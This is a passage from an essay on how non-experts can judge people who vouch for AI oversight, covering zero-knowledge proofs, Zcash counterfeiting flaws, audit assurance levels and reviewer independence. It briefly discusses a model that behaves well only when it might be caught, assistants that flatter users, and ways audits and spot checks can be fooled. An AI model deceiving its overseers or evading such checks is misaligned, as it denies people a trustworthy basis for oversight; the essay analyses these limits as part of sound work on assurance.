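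Assessors of AI are harder still for a layperson to judge, though some of Anderson's criteria still apply. A citizen may be able to find out that an assessor has misquoted a critic or concealed a payment. She can learn less from an assessor's refusal to share data, since a confidentiality agreement could explain it whether the work was careful or careless. Consensus is the least useful criterion here, because so few people are allowed to see Company X's training records that a citizen who waited for a consensus might never reach a judgement.

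### Fields without a litmus test

Many people can judge an axe-thrower without knowing how to throw an axe, because they can see whether the axe hits the target. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if it has a litmus test like this, a result that lets people without the expertise see whether an expert succeeded or failed. Most passengers can't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they know that planes rarely crash, and this litmus test gives them a reason to trust the whole profession and its licences.

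Nguyen calls a field subtle if it has no such test. He suggests number theory as an example, since he couldn't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. A subtle field can still earn trust through a connection to an obvious one. Particle physics can do so because nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. He calls subtle fields without such a connection cognitive islands, where only someone with expertise can recognise it in others. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

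Laypeople can check more in cryptography than its difficult mathematics suggests. Some encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the factors of very large numbers. Specialists may argue about whether anyone could factor a particular number, but if someone publishes the factors, anyone can multiply them with ordinary software. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. A flaw in a zero-knowledge proof system could be just as obvious if someone got the checking software to accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

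A public break shows that whoever vouched for the system was wrong, but a year without one doesn't show they were right, because an attacker might have kept a break secret.

Alignment assessment examines whether an AI system reliably does what its developers intend, including when they aren't watching. Some of its claims have litmus tests, as the table shows, but one of the most important claims often has none.

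| Claim | What a layperson might see | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| This mechanic can replace brake pads | The new brakes work | Whether the old pads needed replacing |
| Nobody can forge this kind of proof | A forged proof of an obvious falsehood | A method of forgery that someone keeps secret |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | The model answers one | Requests that nobody has tried |
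| The model wouldn't deceive its operators even if it could get away with it | Often nothing that would settle it | What the model would do if nobody could catch it |

Levy gives the brake example to show that even a visible success may leave open whether the expert's advice was right. The last claim is harder to test because an honest model and one that behaves well only when it might get caught could produce the same clean results. Catching the model in a lie would show that the assessor was wrong, but a year without incident is consistent with either kind of model.

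Alignment assessors borrow methods from fields with better tests, such as statistics and computer security. This gives them less credibility than particle physics gets from nuclear engineering, because reactors depend on the physics and work. It is hard to name anything that visibly works only because alignment assessments are correct. Still, some of the assessors' claims can fail in public, so the field may be closer to what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, a near-island whose tests and connections are obscure. He suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example.

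Nguyen argues that expert testimony can still be useful on a cognitive island, because people with fairly good judgement can find good advisers there. He worries that people with poor judgement will tend to choose bad advisers, who will make their judgement worse. They can get trapped this way without being lazy or dishonest. A citizen who starts out convinced that AI is harmless may find reassuring assessors the most sensible and learn from them to dismiss the others. Someone convinced that disaster is certain could make the opposite mistake.

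Communities can learn whom to trust if they can see who performs well. Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulated communities using a large set of probability judgements made by real people. Each simulated agent gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed it. The agents came to defer according to performance, and they learned faster when they shared information about reputations. The result is encouraging for fields such as weather forecasting, where everyone soon learns who was right, but much less so for fields where nobody can measure performance.

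### Whether the usual signs can justify trust

Levy agrees that credentials, consensus and the other usual signs of expertise are appropriate guides, and that people already use them. He denies that they are enough for a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust. In lasting disputes, both sides tend to have articulate speakers with impressive qualifications. Frederick Seitz had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences, yet he became an ally of the people Levy, following two historians, calls "merchants of doubt". Levy argues that if one of the usual signs could easily settle such a dispute, people would probably have settled it already.

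A novice who examines the signs closely soon needs expertise to interpret them. Scientists have to rely on one another, so a novice who suspects them of groupthink would need to know how much reliance is normal in their field. Levy concludes that people use the signs to extend trust they already have, such as from a university to its graduates. Someone who trusts unreliable institutions can do this just as conscientiously. One citizen might believe an assessor because Company X praised him, while another distrusts him because a campaign group criticised him. Both are relying on organisations they trust, and checking more carefully might not bring them closer to agreement.

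Johnny Brennan is more hopeful, though with reservations. According to Levy, Brennan suggested in 2020 that novices should also examine how they judge experts. A citizen could ask whether she would accept the same qualification from someone whose conclusion she disliked. This might expose a double standard, but it wouldn't help someone who applied the same standard to everyone and still trusted the wrong institutions.

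Levy's argument is most convincing for entrenched disputes in which easy checks have already failed. It applies less to a new field such as AI assessment, where many people may not have tried them yet. A citizen might discover that a supposed evaluator has never published an evaluation, or that his degree is fake. Levy accepts that the usual signs of expertise filter out some unreliable testimony. A citizen can use them to spot a clumsy pretender, even if they don't show which of two well-qualified assessors is better.

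Grundmann argues that laypeople should rely on science as an institution. When it works properly, it admits people with training or talent, exposes them to open competition and rewards critical thinking. Laypeople can therefore treat its members as experts in a minimal sense and follow what they agree on, unless they learn that the institution has violated its own standards. This argument gives laypeople little reason yet to trust AI assessors, because confidentiality shields assessors from the open competition that makes membership of the scientific community evidence of expertise.

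Levy proposes making signs of trustworthiness more reliable instead of teaching novices to read them better. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer know sellers personally. A public register of qualified AI assessors might serve a similar purpose, but only if the people running it could recognise good assessment and refuse a company's preferred candidate.

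### Asking an AI system to choose

A citizen who can't decide between two cryptographers might paste their statements into an AI assistant and ask which one to believe. She could easily check some of its help. It might find the cryptographers' publications, point out that one of them used to work for Company X, or notice that the announcement doesn't include a limit. It could also explain the technical terms so that she understands the claim that the proof leaves out some chips, but she still wouldn't know whether the claim was true.

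If she asks the assistant for a verdict, she has to decide whether to rely on its judgement. Like Max, an assistant that only repeats what cryptographers have published can pass on good answers but can't settle a disagreement between its sources. One that can work through the mathematics may be an expert by Grundmann's definition, and possibly a better one than either cryptographer. But she would need a reason to think it was competent, which is the problem she started with.

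The signs a novice might use to judge a human expert can be even less helpful with an AI assistant. An assistant may write just as fluently when it is wrong, so fluency is almost no evidence that its answer is right. Its scores on published tests are a kind of credential, but to rely on them she would have to trust the people who designed and ran the tests. On Watson's account, authority depends on being in a better position to judge, and having millions of users doesn't put an assistant in that position.

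She can see some of the assistant's successes for herself. Levy observes that he can tell when ChatGPT is working, though he has little hope of understanding how it works, because a breakdown produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. That ChatGPT works shows that its engineers can build a chatbot, but not that the chatbot can pick the right cryptographer. A better test would be to give the assistant several proof systems, some with flaws known to the testers, and see whether it finds the flaws. They would have to be new flaws, since the assistant might otherwise be repeating its training data.

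If she makes clear which answer she wants, an assistant that tends to agree with its users could also reinforce her mistakes, leaving her in the kind of echo chamber that Nguyen describes.

Using the assistant therefore makes her rely less on the two cryptographers and more on the company that built the assistant and the people who tested it, which is a particular problem if that company is Company X. The assistant may still be worth using for the published mathematics, because outsiders can test assistants on many examples and other experts can check the answers. It is much less useful for judging the inspection of the training run, because the assistant can work only from what others have disclosed unless Company X gives it access to confidential records.

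## What a cryptographer and an auditor can each vouch for

Suppose a competent cryptographer and a competent auditor both vouch for Company X's announcement. The citizen still needs to know which part of it each of them checked. The cryptographer may have read a mathematical paper without seeing the company's code, while the auditor may have spent weeks in the company's offices without being able to follow the paper. Perhaps neither of them checked that the proof was about the right training run.

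### Four layers of a cryptographic assurance

A cryptographic assurance has four layers, and a failure in any of them can make the whole assurance worthless. Different people can vouch for different layers.

| Layer | What someone has to vouch for | Who can speak for it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Anyone who could forge a proof could also solve a certain mathematical problem | Cryptographers who have checked the argument |
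| Hardness assumption | Nobody can solve that problem in a reasonable time | Researchers who have tried to solve it, though they can report only that they failed |
| Code | The software carries out the method correctly | Engineers who have read and tested the software |
| Match | The proved statement is the one the public cares about | People who know what the statement leaves out, such as inspectors who have visited the data centre |

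The theorem shows that forging a proof is at least as hard as solving the problem, but not that the problem is hard. Nobody has proved that any problem of the kind cryptographers rely on is hard. Doing so would settle a famous open question in mathematics, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has solutions that are easy to find.

A cryptographer who calls a problem hard is reporting that many capable people have tried to solve it and failed. Their failure is evidence that the problem is hard, because solving it would have made them famous. But no single observation can establish that no attack exists, and one working attack is enough to refute the claim. In 2022, such an attack broke SIKE, an encryption method that had survived years of study. The theorem is still valuable because it turns the vague worry that someone might forge a proof into a precise question that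 many mathematicians have studied.

Cryptographers are often poorly placed to judge the match. A cryptographer may be able to confirm that the recorded training stayed below a limit, but she can't tell from the proof whether the records are complete. The citizen can judge part of the match herself if the company publishes the exact statement it proved.

### How a zero-knowledge proof convinces

The theorem for a zero-knowledge proof usually includes the chance that a cheat gets through. In the coloured-ball example, repetition made that chance very small. A version with paper envelopes is closer to how digital proofs work.

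Suppose a woman knows a route through 50 towns that visits each of them exactly once. Such routes can be extremely hard to find, and she wants to convince a friend that one exists without showing it to him. They both know which towns have a direct road between them. They repeat the following steps:

1. She gives the towns random new names. For every pair of renamed towns, she writes down whether a road joins them and seals the answer in its own envelope.
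2. The friend tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, she opens all the envelopes and reveals the new names, so he can see that she copied the road map accurately. If it lands tails, she opens only the envelopes for the roads on her route, so he can see that the copy contains a route through all 50 towns.

After tails, he doesn't know which town is which, so he learns nothing about where the route runs. If no route exists, she can prepare an accurate copy or a false one that contains a route, but not one that passes both tests. She has to guess how the coin will land before she seals the envelopes, so she passes each round with probability 1/2.

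As with the coloured balls, a cheat survives 20 rounds once in 1,048,576 attempts, and 30 rounds about once in a billion. These figures assume that she can't change what is in an envelope after the coin lands. Digital versions use cryptography instead of paper envelopes, and she can't change the contents as long as the hardness assumption holds.

A cheat would have a one in a million chance of passing, but that is not the chance that the route doesn't exist. To work out how confident to be, the friend needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The woman is certain to pass 20 rounds if she has a route and has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance if there is none, so the likelihood ratio is 1,048,576. If the friend first thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against a route, he should now think they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

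### Why a recording convinces nobody else

A video of the 20 rounds wouldn't convince the woman's neighbour, because she and her friend could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand, just as with the coloured balls. The method keeps her route secret for the same reason. Anyone could stage such a video without knowing a route, so watching one can't reveal it. The friend is convinced because he knows he tossed the coin fairly, which the video can't show the neighbour.

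The philosopher Kenny Easwaran describes a similar gap in mathematics in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). One of his examples is the Miller–Rabin test, a quick way to check whether a large number is prime by picking smaller numbers at random and doing a short calculation with each. If the large number is prime, no calculation will indicate otherwise. If it isn't, the calculation will show this for at least three-quarters of the smaller numbers. The chance that one random pick fails to show it is then at most 1/4, and the chance that ten picks all fail is at most 1 in 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576.

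The tester could publish the ten numbers and all the calculations, but a sceptical reader would still have reason to doubt the result. Up to a quarter of the smaller numbers might fail to reveal that a large number isn't prime, and a dishonest tester could have picked ten of those. The reader has to trust that the tester chose the numbers at random.

Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. An ordinary deductive proof is transferable, so a mathematician can learn from one even if a known liar wrote it. The published results of a primality test are not transferable, because the reader also needs to know how the tester chose the numbers. Easwaran doesn't discuss zero-knowledge proofs, but his argument applies equally to the video.

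Jeffrey Jackson's *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009) replies that parts of Easwaran's definition are unsuitable and that randomised arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. Easwaran had already considered letting readers repeat the test with their own random numbers. He agrees that this is useful, as it is when scientists repeat an experiment, but thinks it gives the reader new evidence and not the original proof. Don Fallis, whose earlier work Easwaran was criticising, argues in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the benefits of transferability can't explain why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs.

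The dispute about definitions matters less for AI oversight than whether outsiders can repeat the test. Anyone can run a primality test on a published number, but Company X decides who can put challenges to it. If the company convinces one assessor through an interactive proof, everyone else has to trust that he chose the challenges himself and didn't reveal them early, so a citizen depends on his honesty as much as she would if he had inspected the company's paper records.

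### Proofs that anyone can check

Cryptographers can remove the need for a trusted coin-tosser with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string that looks random. The prover prepares the digital envelopes for every round, runs them through the hash function and uses the result as the coin tosses. She can't adjust the envelopes to suit the tosses, because changing an envelope changes the tosses. Anyone can later run the same hash function to confirm that she opened the right envelopes.

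Easwaran considers a similar repair for primality tests, in which everyone takes their test numbers from a fixed list, such as the digits of pi. He points out that an author who knows the list in advance could look for a number that passes but isn't prime.

A cheat who uses Fiat–Shamir can prepare a set of envelopes, compute the tosses, and start again with new envelopes until the tosses suit her. With 20 rounds she would need about a million attempts, which a computer can make quickly, and nobody would see the failures. A friend at the table would have caught her within the first few attempts. Designers therefore make each attempt far less likely to succeed. With 128 rounds she would need about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second.

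The citizen still has to take someone's word that a publicly checkable proof is valid, but she no longer has to rely on one person whom Company X let in. Any cryptographer can check the proof, so she benefits from outside scrutiny as she would if the company published its records. This protection is strongest when the company publishes the software too. It doesn't cover facts outside the proof, such as whether the company did more training elsewhere.

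### Flaws that experts missed

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to check payments while hiding who paid whom and how much. A forged proof would let someone create coins from nothing. Zcash has had two flaws that made this possible, one in the mathematics and one in the code, and both lasted for years.

The Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed Zcash, reported that its cryptographer Ariel Gabizon discovered the earlier flaw in March 2018. Zcash had launched in 2016 with a proof system from a 2014 paper. The paper's setup procedure mistakenly produced extra values, and anyone who had them could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of a different one. The code that Zcash users ran left these values out, but they appeared in a public record of the setup.

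The 2014 paper had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on the proof for an earlier, similar scheme. A Microsoft researcher found a different mistake in the paper in 2015 but seems to have missed this one, and the company's own cryptographers overlooked it even while trying to write the missing proof. People who vouched for the system were therefore vouching for a theorem nobody had properly proved. A layperson couldn't have found the error, but she could have asked whether anyone had published a security proof for this exact version.

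A mistake in a widely used paper can also affect everyone who builds on it. Fortune (2019) reported that smaller projects were still vulnerable when the mistake became public, apparently including Bitcoin Private, whose coins had a total market value of $18 million.

Another weakness is that security theorems for the Fiat–Shamir heuristic usually treat the hash function's outputs as truly random, although a real hash function is a program anyone can run. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on a cryptography blog, calls such idealised models "bogus" and warns that they can make people trust schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

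The post discusses a 2025 paper in which Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system that used Fiat–Shamir. They constructed a program for which they could produce a valid-looking proof of a false result. Roughly, the program ran the hash function itself, so it could take account of challenges that were supposed to be unpredictable. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it behaved exactly as before but let them "prove" any result they wanted.

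In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the programs involved are highly contrived. His reassurance is most convincing when the person making the proof didn't write the program, but Company X would probably write its own training program. Someone would have to read the code to rule out this kind of attack, because the rewritten programs still give the right answers and would pass a test that checked only those.

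The later Zcash flaw was in the code. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 in Orchard, a part of Zcash that had been in use since May 2022. Orchard's programmers had translated the rules for a valid payment into a set of equations, known as a circuit, but had left one part of it too loosely constrained. *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (Schneier, 2026) describes the result as a check that didn't enforce the rules it appeared to enforce. The proofs did show that payments satisfied the equations, so the theorem and the hardness assumption could both have been true even though the equations required too little.

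Shielded Labs hired Hornby in April to look for such flaws. He found this one using Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8, the day after its release, and wrote a program that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Developers fixed the flaw within days. Because Orchard hides payments so well, cryptography alone can't show whether anyone had exploited the flaw earlier.

Wilcox and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because many of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw for years. The Electric Coin Company made the same argument about the earlier flaw. The argument has some force, since a flaw that experts miss is probably hard for criminals to find. But it also shows that the experts' failure to find a flaw had established little about the code. Wilcox and colleagues themselves tell users not to rely on their assessment or anyone else's.

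Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* describes Ironwood, a proposed upgrade that would let users check the supply of coins for themselves. It would stop people from moving more coins out of Orchard than had legitimately entered it, a number Zooko Wilcox puts at 4.5 million. He says Ironwood's priority is verifying that the current supply is sound, which he distinguishes from the claim that nobody created counterfeit coins.

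Someone who owns coins in Orchard might care whether they can withdraw them. If a counterfeiter had withdrawn fake coins first, those withdrawals would have used up part of the limit, and some honest owners might be unable to withdraw their own coins. Those owners would have lost money even though the total supply was correct and the proof of it valid.

### What a proof about an AI model covers

A similar mismatch can arise with AI. A company could publish a cryptographic commitment to a model, a short string that ties the company to that exact model without revealing the model itself. The company could then attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. A customer who paid for the company's best model could then be confident that the answer didn't come from a cheaper one.

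Researchers have built proofs of this kind for language models, but generating one takes far more computation than running the model. Proving that a company carried out an entire training run correctly is harder still, because training a leading model takes vastly more computation than answering a question.

Even a perfect proof of this kind wouldn't show that the model was safe. If the committed model output instructions for making a nerve agent, Company X could produce a valid proof that the instructions came from that model. The proof also wouldn't rule out other models. The company could run a second model on other chips without publishing a commitment to it, and every proof about the first model would remain valid.

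The proofs would be more useful if safety evaluators named the commitment in their reports. Customers could then confirm that they were using the model the evaluators had tested, not one the company had changed afterwards. They would still have to take the evaluators' word for how the tests went.

An inspector could also check a training run without a full proof, by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. Suppose Company X divides the records of a run into 10,000 segments and commits to all of them before the inspector chooses which to repeat. His chance of catching at least one false segment depends on how many there are:

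| False segments | Chance of detection if he repeats 100 | Chance of detection if he repeats 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% |

Spot checks are good at catching widespread falsification but bad at catching a small change that matters a great deal. Chips can also round numbers slightly differently when they repeat the same calculation, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might try to hide changes within that tolerance. The public can't confirm the result for itself either, because it has to trust that the inspector chose the segments at random and kept his choice secret until the company had committed to its records.

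Outside experts can examine the theorem, the hardness assumption and any code the company publishes. Finding out whether the company left a training run out of its records requires looking beyond what it chose to prove, which is usually an auditor's job.

### What an auditor assumes about the company

An auditor can look for things that no proof covers, such as a room full of unrecorded chips, but he often relies on the company to show him where to look. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much confidence an audit can support. The levels differ partly in how far the auditor must assume the company is honest.

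| Level | Reliance on the company's honesty | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less reliance on the company's statements, more access to non-public information and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
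| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2, but not enough to rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 faced technical and organisational obstacles, and they called for research and early trials to overcome them. They thought even the best audits at the time relied on the assumption that the company wasn't seriously deceiving the auditors. An auditor working at AAL-1 can report that he found no breach in the records he saw, but he can't vouch that nobody forged them.

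A customer who thinks Company X is honest but careless may find an AAL-1 audit very useful, because auditors can catch mistakes the company would have wanted to fix. A citizen who suspects the company of hiding a training run gets much less from the audit, because the auditor assumed that the company hadn't hidden one.

More access doesn't automatically remove the assumption. An embedded assessor, who works inside a company temporarily, may see as much as an ordinary employee, but companies can keep secrets from their employees too. When Gabizon found the Zcash flaw in 2018, only four people at the company knew about it for the next eight months. They hid it from their own engineers and publicly claimed that someone had deleted the record of the setup by accident. They did this to stop criminals from exploiting the flaw, which they later disclosed. But an embedded assessor with an engineer's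 access would probably have believed the cover story.

Auditors can also check the wrong thing carefully. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system or company from a part of it. For example, an evaluator might show that a model refuses dangerous requests from the public, while employees use a version without the same safeguards. The finding would be correct, but it wouldn't support a claim that Company X had its AI under control.

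### "We found no breach" and "there was no breach"

The announcement about Company X included the phrase "no breach was found", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that there was no breach. How strongly the audit supports that conclusion depends on how likely the auditors were to find a breach if there was one.

Suppose the citizen initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Company X broke the limit. The auditors report any breach they find and never raise a false alarm. If their audit would catch a breach 80% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance of a breach to about 2%. If it would catch one only 10% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 9%. The likelihood ratios are 5 for the thorough audit and 1.1 for the superficial one, compared with more than a million for 20 rounds of the envelope test.

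The cryptographer can calculate her likelihood ratio from the rules of the procedure, though it holds only if the assumption and the code are sound. The auditor has no such formula, because nobody chose Company X's possible breaches at random from a known list. His 80% would be an estimate based on experience, if he gave a figure at all.

The auditor's estimate also depends on what kind of breach he has in mind. Suppose he would find 80% of careless breaches but only 5% of those the company tried to hide, and the citizen considers the two kinds equally likely. A clean report then lowers the chance of a breach from 10% to only about 6%, and more than four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from hidden breaches. Auditing more often with the same methods might do little to reduce that risk, because the same way of hiding a breach could work every time.

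The response to the earlier Zcash flaw shows that a clean result can be weak evidence. The Electric Coin Company said it had seen no evidence of counterfeiting, partly because the total number of coins in the hidden part of the system had never fallen below zero. Suppose honest users had put in 1,000 coins and a counterfeiter had created and withdrawn another 300. The total would have been 700, and nobody would have noticed, because this check could expose counterfeiting only if people withdrew more coins than honest users had put in. The company also searched for a trace of an attack and found none, but it said only that an attack might leave one.

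Good auditors state the limits of their work. In its *Audit of Zcash*, zkSecurity warned that finding no issues in an area didn't guarantee that there were none. The firm also examined the equations in Orchard's circuit using formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about a program. It reported high confidence that the circuit was sound relative to the published Zcash specification. Formal verification can justify a claim that certain bugs are absent, not just that nobody found them, but only if the specification contains the right rules.

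An audit's conclusion can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that AI systems change so often that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. For example, a company could satisfy an auditor on Monday and start a new training run on Tuesday, which the audit report would not cover. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and treat it as void when those conditions change.

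Company X's auditors could have written something more informative than "no breach was found":

> "Over 12 working days in September, we examined the records that Company X gave us for one training run and visited two of its four data centres. We found no sign that the run exceeded the limit. We did not test whether the records were genuine."

A citizen needs no training in cryptography or auditing to notice that they didn't visit the other two data centres.

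## Independent judgement and the weight of numbers

Company X could respond to doubts about one audit by hiring more auditors. Suppose five firms examine the training run and all report no breach. If each firm searched the data centres itself, the later ones could have caught what the first one missed. But if the other four just read the first firm's report and signed it, the citizen has the evidence of only one audit.

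Independence here means forming a judgement without simply adopting someone else's. It differs from financial independence, since two auditors paid by Company X could reach their judgements separately, and two unpaid volunteers could copy each other.

### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman argues that when a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a novice who has heard the guru's opinion gets no further evidence for it by learning that a thousand followers share it. The same is true of a rumour that spreads among people who never had access to the facts. This holds even if the followers are reliable. If the guru is right 90% of the time, so is each follower, but they are all wrong whenever he is.

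Some methods of combining opinions don't account for this. In a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, a listener gives some weight to everyone whose opinion she considers better than a random guess. Goldman points out that each of the guru's followers would pull her further towards his view.

Goldman's formal argument uses the likelihood ratio. Let H be the claim that there was no breach, and let A and B stand for the first and second auditors each reporting that H is true. P(A | H) means the probability that the first auditor reports this if H is true. The chance that both auditors report H is the chance that the first does, multiplied by the chance that the second does given that the first has. Applying this rule to the case where H is true and the case where it is false gives:

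> P(A and B | H) ÷ P(A and B | not H) = [P(A | H) ÷ P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A and H) ÷ P(B | A and not H)]

The bracket without B is the likelihood ratio of the first auditor's report alone. The bracket with B gives the weight the second auditor's report adds, by comparing how likely he is to agree with the first auditor when she is right and when she is wrong.

A blind follower agrees whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities are 1 and the bracket equals 1. Multiplying by it changes nothing. Goldman also describes a non-discriminating reflector, who agrees only some of the time, but equally often whether the claim is true or false. If he agrees 80% of the time either way, the bracket is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is again 1. His agreement therefore adds no evidence, even though his occasional disagreements might make him look like an independent thinker.

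The second auditor's agreement therefore adds evidence for H only if he is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false. Conditional independence is the ideal case, in which only the truth of the matter links the two auditors' opinions, but Goldman holds that partial independence is enough for the second report to add evidence.

He describes two ways to achieve it. The second auditor can reach a conclusion without relying on the first at all, as when two people witness the same event from different windows. The second auditor can also start from the first one's report, look for objections it never considered, and agree only after ruling them out. For example, if an auditor notices that nobody tested whether Company X's records were genuine, tests them himself and then endorses the earlier finding, he has added evidence even though he read that finding first.

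Goldman thinks novices can often expect scientists to form their views at least partly independently, because scientists criticise one another's work. He contrasts this with an extreme view that Philip Kitcher attributes to Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, on which scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists and never reflect nature. If that were true, another scientist's agreement would add no evidence for a claim.

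### How much a second or tenth reviewer adds

Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 50% chance that Company X broke the limit. Each reviewer reports no breach with probability 0.9 if there was none and 0.3 if there was one. One clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which raises her confidence that there was no breach to 75%. A second clean report from a conditionally independent reviewer triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%.

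Suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time and does his own work the other half. Once the first has reported no breach, the second will agree with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if there was none and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if there was one. His agreement multiplies the odds that there was no breach by about 1.46 instead of 3, so the citizen's confidence rises only to about 81%.

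Frequent agreement doesn't show that reviewers are copying each other. In this example, each reviewer has a 60% chance of reporting no breach before anyone knows the result. Once the first reviewer reports no breach, the chance that a conditionally independent second reviewer will do the same rises to 75%, because the first report makes it more likely that there was no breach. Good reviewers often agree because they respond to the same facts.

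A large enough number of reviewers can make up for copying, which reduces what each report adds, but not for a blind spot they all share. Suppose that if there was a breach, there is a 10% chance that Company X hid it from every reviewer, perhaps by giving them all the same forged records. The reviewers would then see the same evidence as if there had been no breach, and would be just as likely to report none.

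However many reviewers there are, the probability that they all miss a breach is then at least a tenth of the probability that they all give a clean report when there was no breach. The likelihood ratio for unanimous clean reports therefore can't exceed 10, so a citizen who started out 50% confident that there was no breach can't end up more than about 91% confident.

| Clean reports | Reviewers are independent | Each later reviewer copies the first half the time | 10% chance that the company hid any breach from everyone |
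|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 93% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 99% | 91% |

The reviewers in the last column are individually as reliable as the others. Their first few reports are useful, but the citizen gains almost nothing from any after the fifth.

An assessor with a different source of evidence could help much more. Suppose she is as reliable as the other reviewers but checks how much electricity the data centre used, which the forged training records wouldn't affect. Her clean report would triple the odds again, raising the citizen's confidence from 91% to about 97%.

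The 10% figure is invented. The citizen couldn't learn the real one from the reports and would have to estimate it from what she knows about the reviewers' sources. If the chance of a shared blind spot were 1%, the joint likelihood ratio could reach 100. If it were 30%, the ratio could never exceed about 3.3, barely more than a single report provides.

### Whether a follower's agreement can ever count

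Goldman says that if a listener knows several people's opinions depend entirely on one another, she shouldn't let more than one of them sway her. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, calls this the non-independence principle and argues that it isn't true in general. He thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing.

The principle can fail when followers choose whom to follow. Suppose the citizen thinks an auditor is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful auditor is as reliable as the reviewers above, while a careless one reports no breach whatever happened. A clean report from this auditor raises the citizen's confidence that no breach occurred from 50% to only about 59%.

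The citizen then learns that an experienced colleague always repeats this auditor's conclusions without looking at the evidence. The colleague has seen many auditors' work and is four times as likely to follow a careful one as a careless one. Given this and the clean report, the probability that the auditor is careful is now about 71%, and the citizen's confidence that there was no breach rises to about 68%. The colleague knows nothing about the training run, but his choice of whom to follow is second-order evidence about the auditor.

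Jennifer Lackey, who defends treating experts as advisers, has also argued that a belief can carry extra weight even when it depends on another person. On her view, people who rely on a source can add weight if they have good reasons to trust it, watch for signs of trouble and would stop relying on it if they found any.

These objections limit Goldman's principle without making his formula wrong. Once the citizen has taken into account the colleague's choice to follow the auditor, hearing the colleague repeat the verdict on Company X adds no evidence, because the colleague would have repeated it whether or not it was true. A third person who follows the auditor only because the colleague does adds no evidence either.

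Coady gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers, but he thinks Goldman's principle points towards an important truth, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people act in turn, and each can see what the earlier ones did. Suppose auditors publish their verdicts in turn, and each auditor's own evidence points to the right answer two times in three. An auditor who finds the case evenly balanced goes by her own evidence.

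The first two auditors report no breach. The third finds signs of one, but their evidence outweighs hers, so she sensibly reports no breach as well. She would have said the same whatever she had found, and so would everyone after her. If there was a breach, the first two have a 1 in 9 chance of both missing it. A hundred auditors could then wrongly report no breach without any of them being careless or dishonest.

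### Why experts should judge for themselves

The third auditor is more likely to be right if she follows the others, but her readers lose the evidence she found. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that this loss gives experts a reason to judge for themselves. In his sense, experts are autonomous about a claim to the extent that their colleagues' opinions don't directly influence their own. They can still read a colleague's arguments and data, as long as they assess these for themselves.

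On Dellsén's account, experts can rationally set aside a colleague's opinion, even though it is evidence, because what they believe can differ from what they treat as true when they speak as experts. He calls the latter expert acceptance. A doctor giving a second opinion may judge only from the symptoms and test results, even if she privately thinks the first doctor's diagnosis is probably right. Likewise, the third auditor could believe that there was no breach and still report that her own inspection pointed to one.

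Dellsén argues that experts' autonomy benefits outsiders, because agreement among experts who make up their own minds is a better guide to the truth. He doesn't claim that autonomy makes individual experts more accurate, since an expert with equally good colleagues is at least as likely to endorse the truth by trusting them as by deciding for herself.

He proves this for two groups that are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true, and whose individual members are equally likely to endorse it. The more autonomous group agrees less often overall. Since both groups agree equally often when the claim is true, the more autonomous group must agree less often when it is false, so its agreement is stronger evidence that the claim is true.

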